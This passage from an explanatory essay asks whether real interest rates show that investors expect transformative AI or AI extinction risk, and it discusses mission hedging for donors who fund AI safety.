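Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, partly because they might die first. The economy's growth rate is g, and σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and g is 2% a year, the real rate is 3%.

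AI could raise the rate in two ways. If it lifted growth to 30% a year, people would expect to be far richer later and have little reason to save now, and the rate would rise to 31%. If instead it brought a 5% yearly chance of extinction, ρ and the rate would each rise by about 5 points, because people would have less reason to save for a future they might not live to see.

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors firmly rejected the idea of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing cheaply or betting that rates would rise. They considered share prices a worse test, because high prices for chipmakers can reflect the hope that AI goes well but not the fear that it goes badly.

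The argument has more direct evidence for growth than for extinction. In data from four countries, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. No such record exists for extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less, but it is only indirect evidence of how the bond market would react.

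#### Objections to the test

Growth "is not really one thing", according to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If AI brought new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might save more now to afford them.

It also matters who gets richer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that the richest investors have the most influence on prices and that growth of 30% would be impossible unless most people benefited.

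Risk also lowers interest rates. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI companies' spending implies long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with so much uncertainty that the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The prospect of a disaster that people would survive has a similar effect, because the fear of being poor makes them save more. If investors feared both extinction and lesser catastrophes, the two fears could roughly offset each other and leave rates little changed.

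#### Rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a great deal since Chow and colleagues advised betting on an increase. The 30-year rate was 3.19% on November 23, 2026, twice its level at the end of 2022 (*US-Anleihen*, 2026), and the 10-year rate reached 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would have lost about 29% of its real value over the period, and a short seller would have gained that amount, less the cost of the trade.

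That doesn't mean investors have come to expect transformative AI. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of this year's rise to a jump in inflation, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points to US tariffs and the start of the war with Iran. AI does play a part, because its developers are borrowing heavily at the same time as governments, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker spending on housing has so far offset the effect of data centers.

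To isolate AI's effect on bonds, researchers have studied how bonds respond to AI news. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found that AI news does not explain why the natural rate of interest, the rate that would prevail without temporary shocks, has risen by about a percentage point since 2020.

Andrews and Farboodi found that rates moved the wrong way around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release either cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as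 extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. The second explanation implies that the chance fell by nearly 3 points over the 30 releases, which is hard to believe unless investors started with a yearly chance at least that high or other news kept raising it between releases.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Good news about AI might make workers fear for their incomes and buy safe bonds. Or it might improve the US government's finances, making its bonds look safer, as The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests. According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields also seem to have risen around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none of the simple explanations accounts for that difference.

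By the Ramsey rule, ordinary growth of 2% would produce about today's 30-year rate, leaving almost nothing to compensate for the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% within ten years should want a rate about 7 percentage points higher. So the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market do not share that view. The objections about inequality and new goods weaken inferences from rates about growth far more than inferences about extinction, because extinction would spare nobody. But investors have never had to price extinction risk before, so the low rate is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

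### The donor's version

Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who disagree with the market borrow now and spend the money on AI safety. Donors could instead hold assets that will be worth most when their cause most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this "mission hedging" and proposed it for foundation endowments. A climate foundation would own shares in oil companies, so that it would have more to spend if the world burned more oil. A donor worried about AI would own AI shares for the same reason, and would collect the gains during the boom, before the disaster.

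Suppose a donor has $1 million, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. Invested in AI shares, the money would grow to $1.8 million in the fast case and shrink to $0.4 million in the slow one. In a broad fund, it would be worth $1.15 million either way, slightly more than the AI shares' average of $1.1 million. The table shows how much good the money does, where one unit is the good done by donating $1 million in the slow case.

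| Good done by a dollar if AI advances fast, compared with slowly | AI shares | Broad fund |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| The same | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Three times as much | 2.90 | 2.30 |

The AI shares are the better choice if a dollar does at least 15% more good in the fast case than in the slow one. That is plausible, since there would be more systems to test and less time to test them. But a boom would also enrich other donors who own AI shares, and many people in AI safety already own them. If their money paid for the best projects first, an extra dollar could do less good than in the slow case. Scandals or accidents might also push AI shares down just as the need for safety work became obvious. And the gains have to come early enough to be useful, because training researchers and passing laws can take years.
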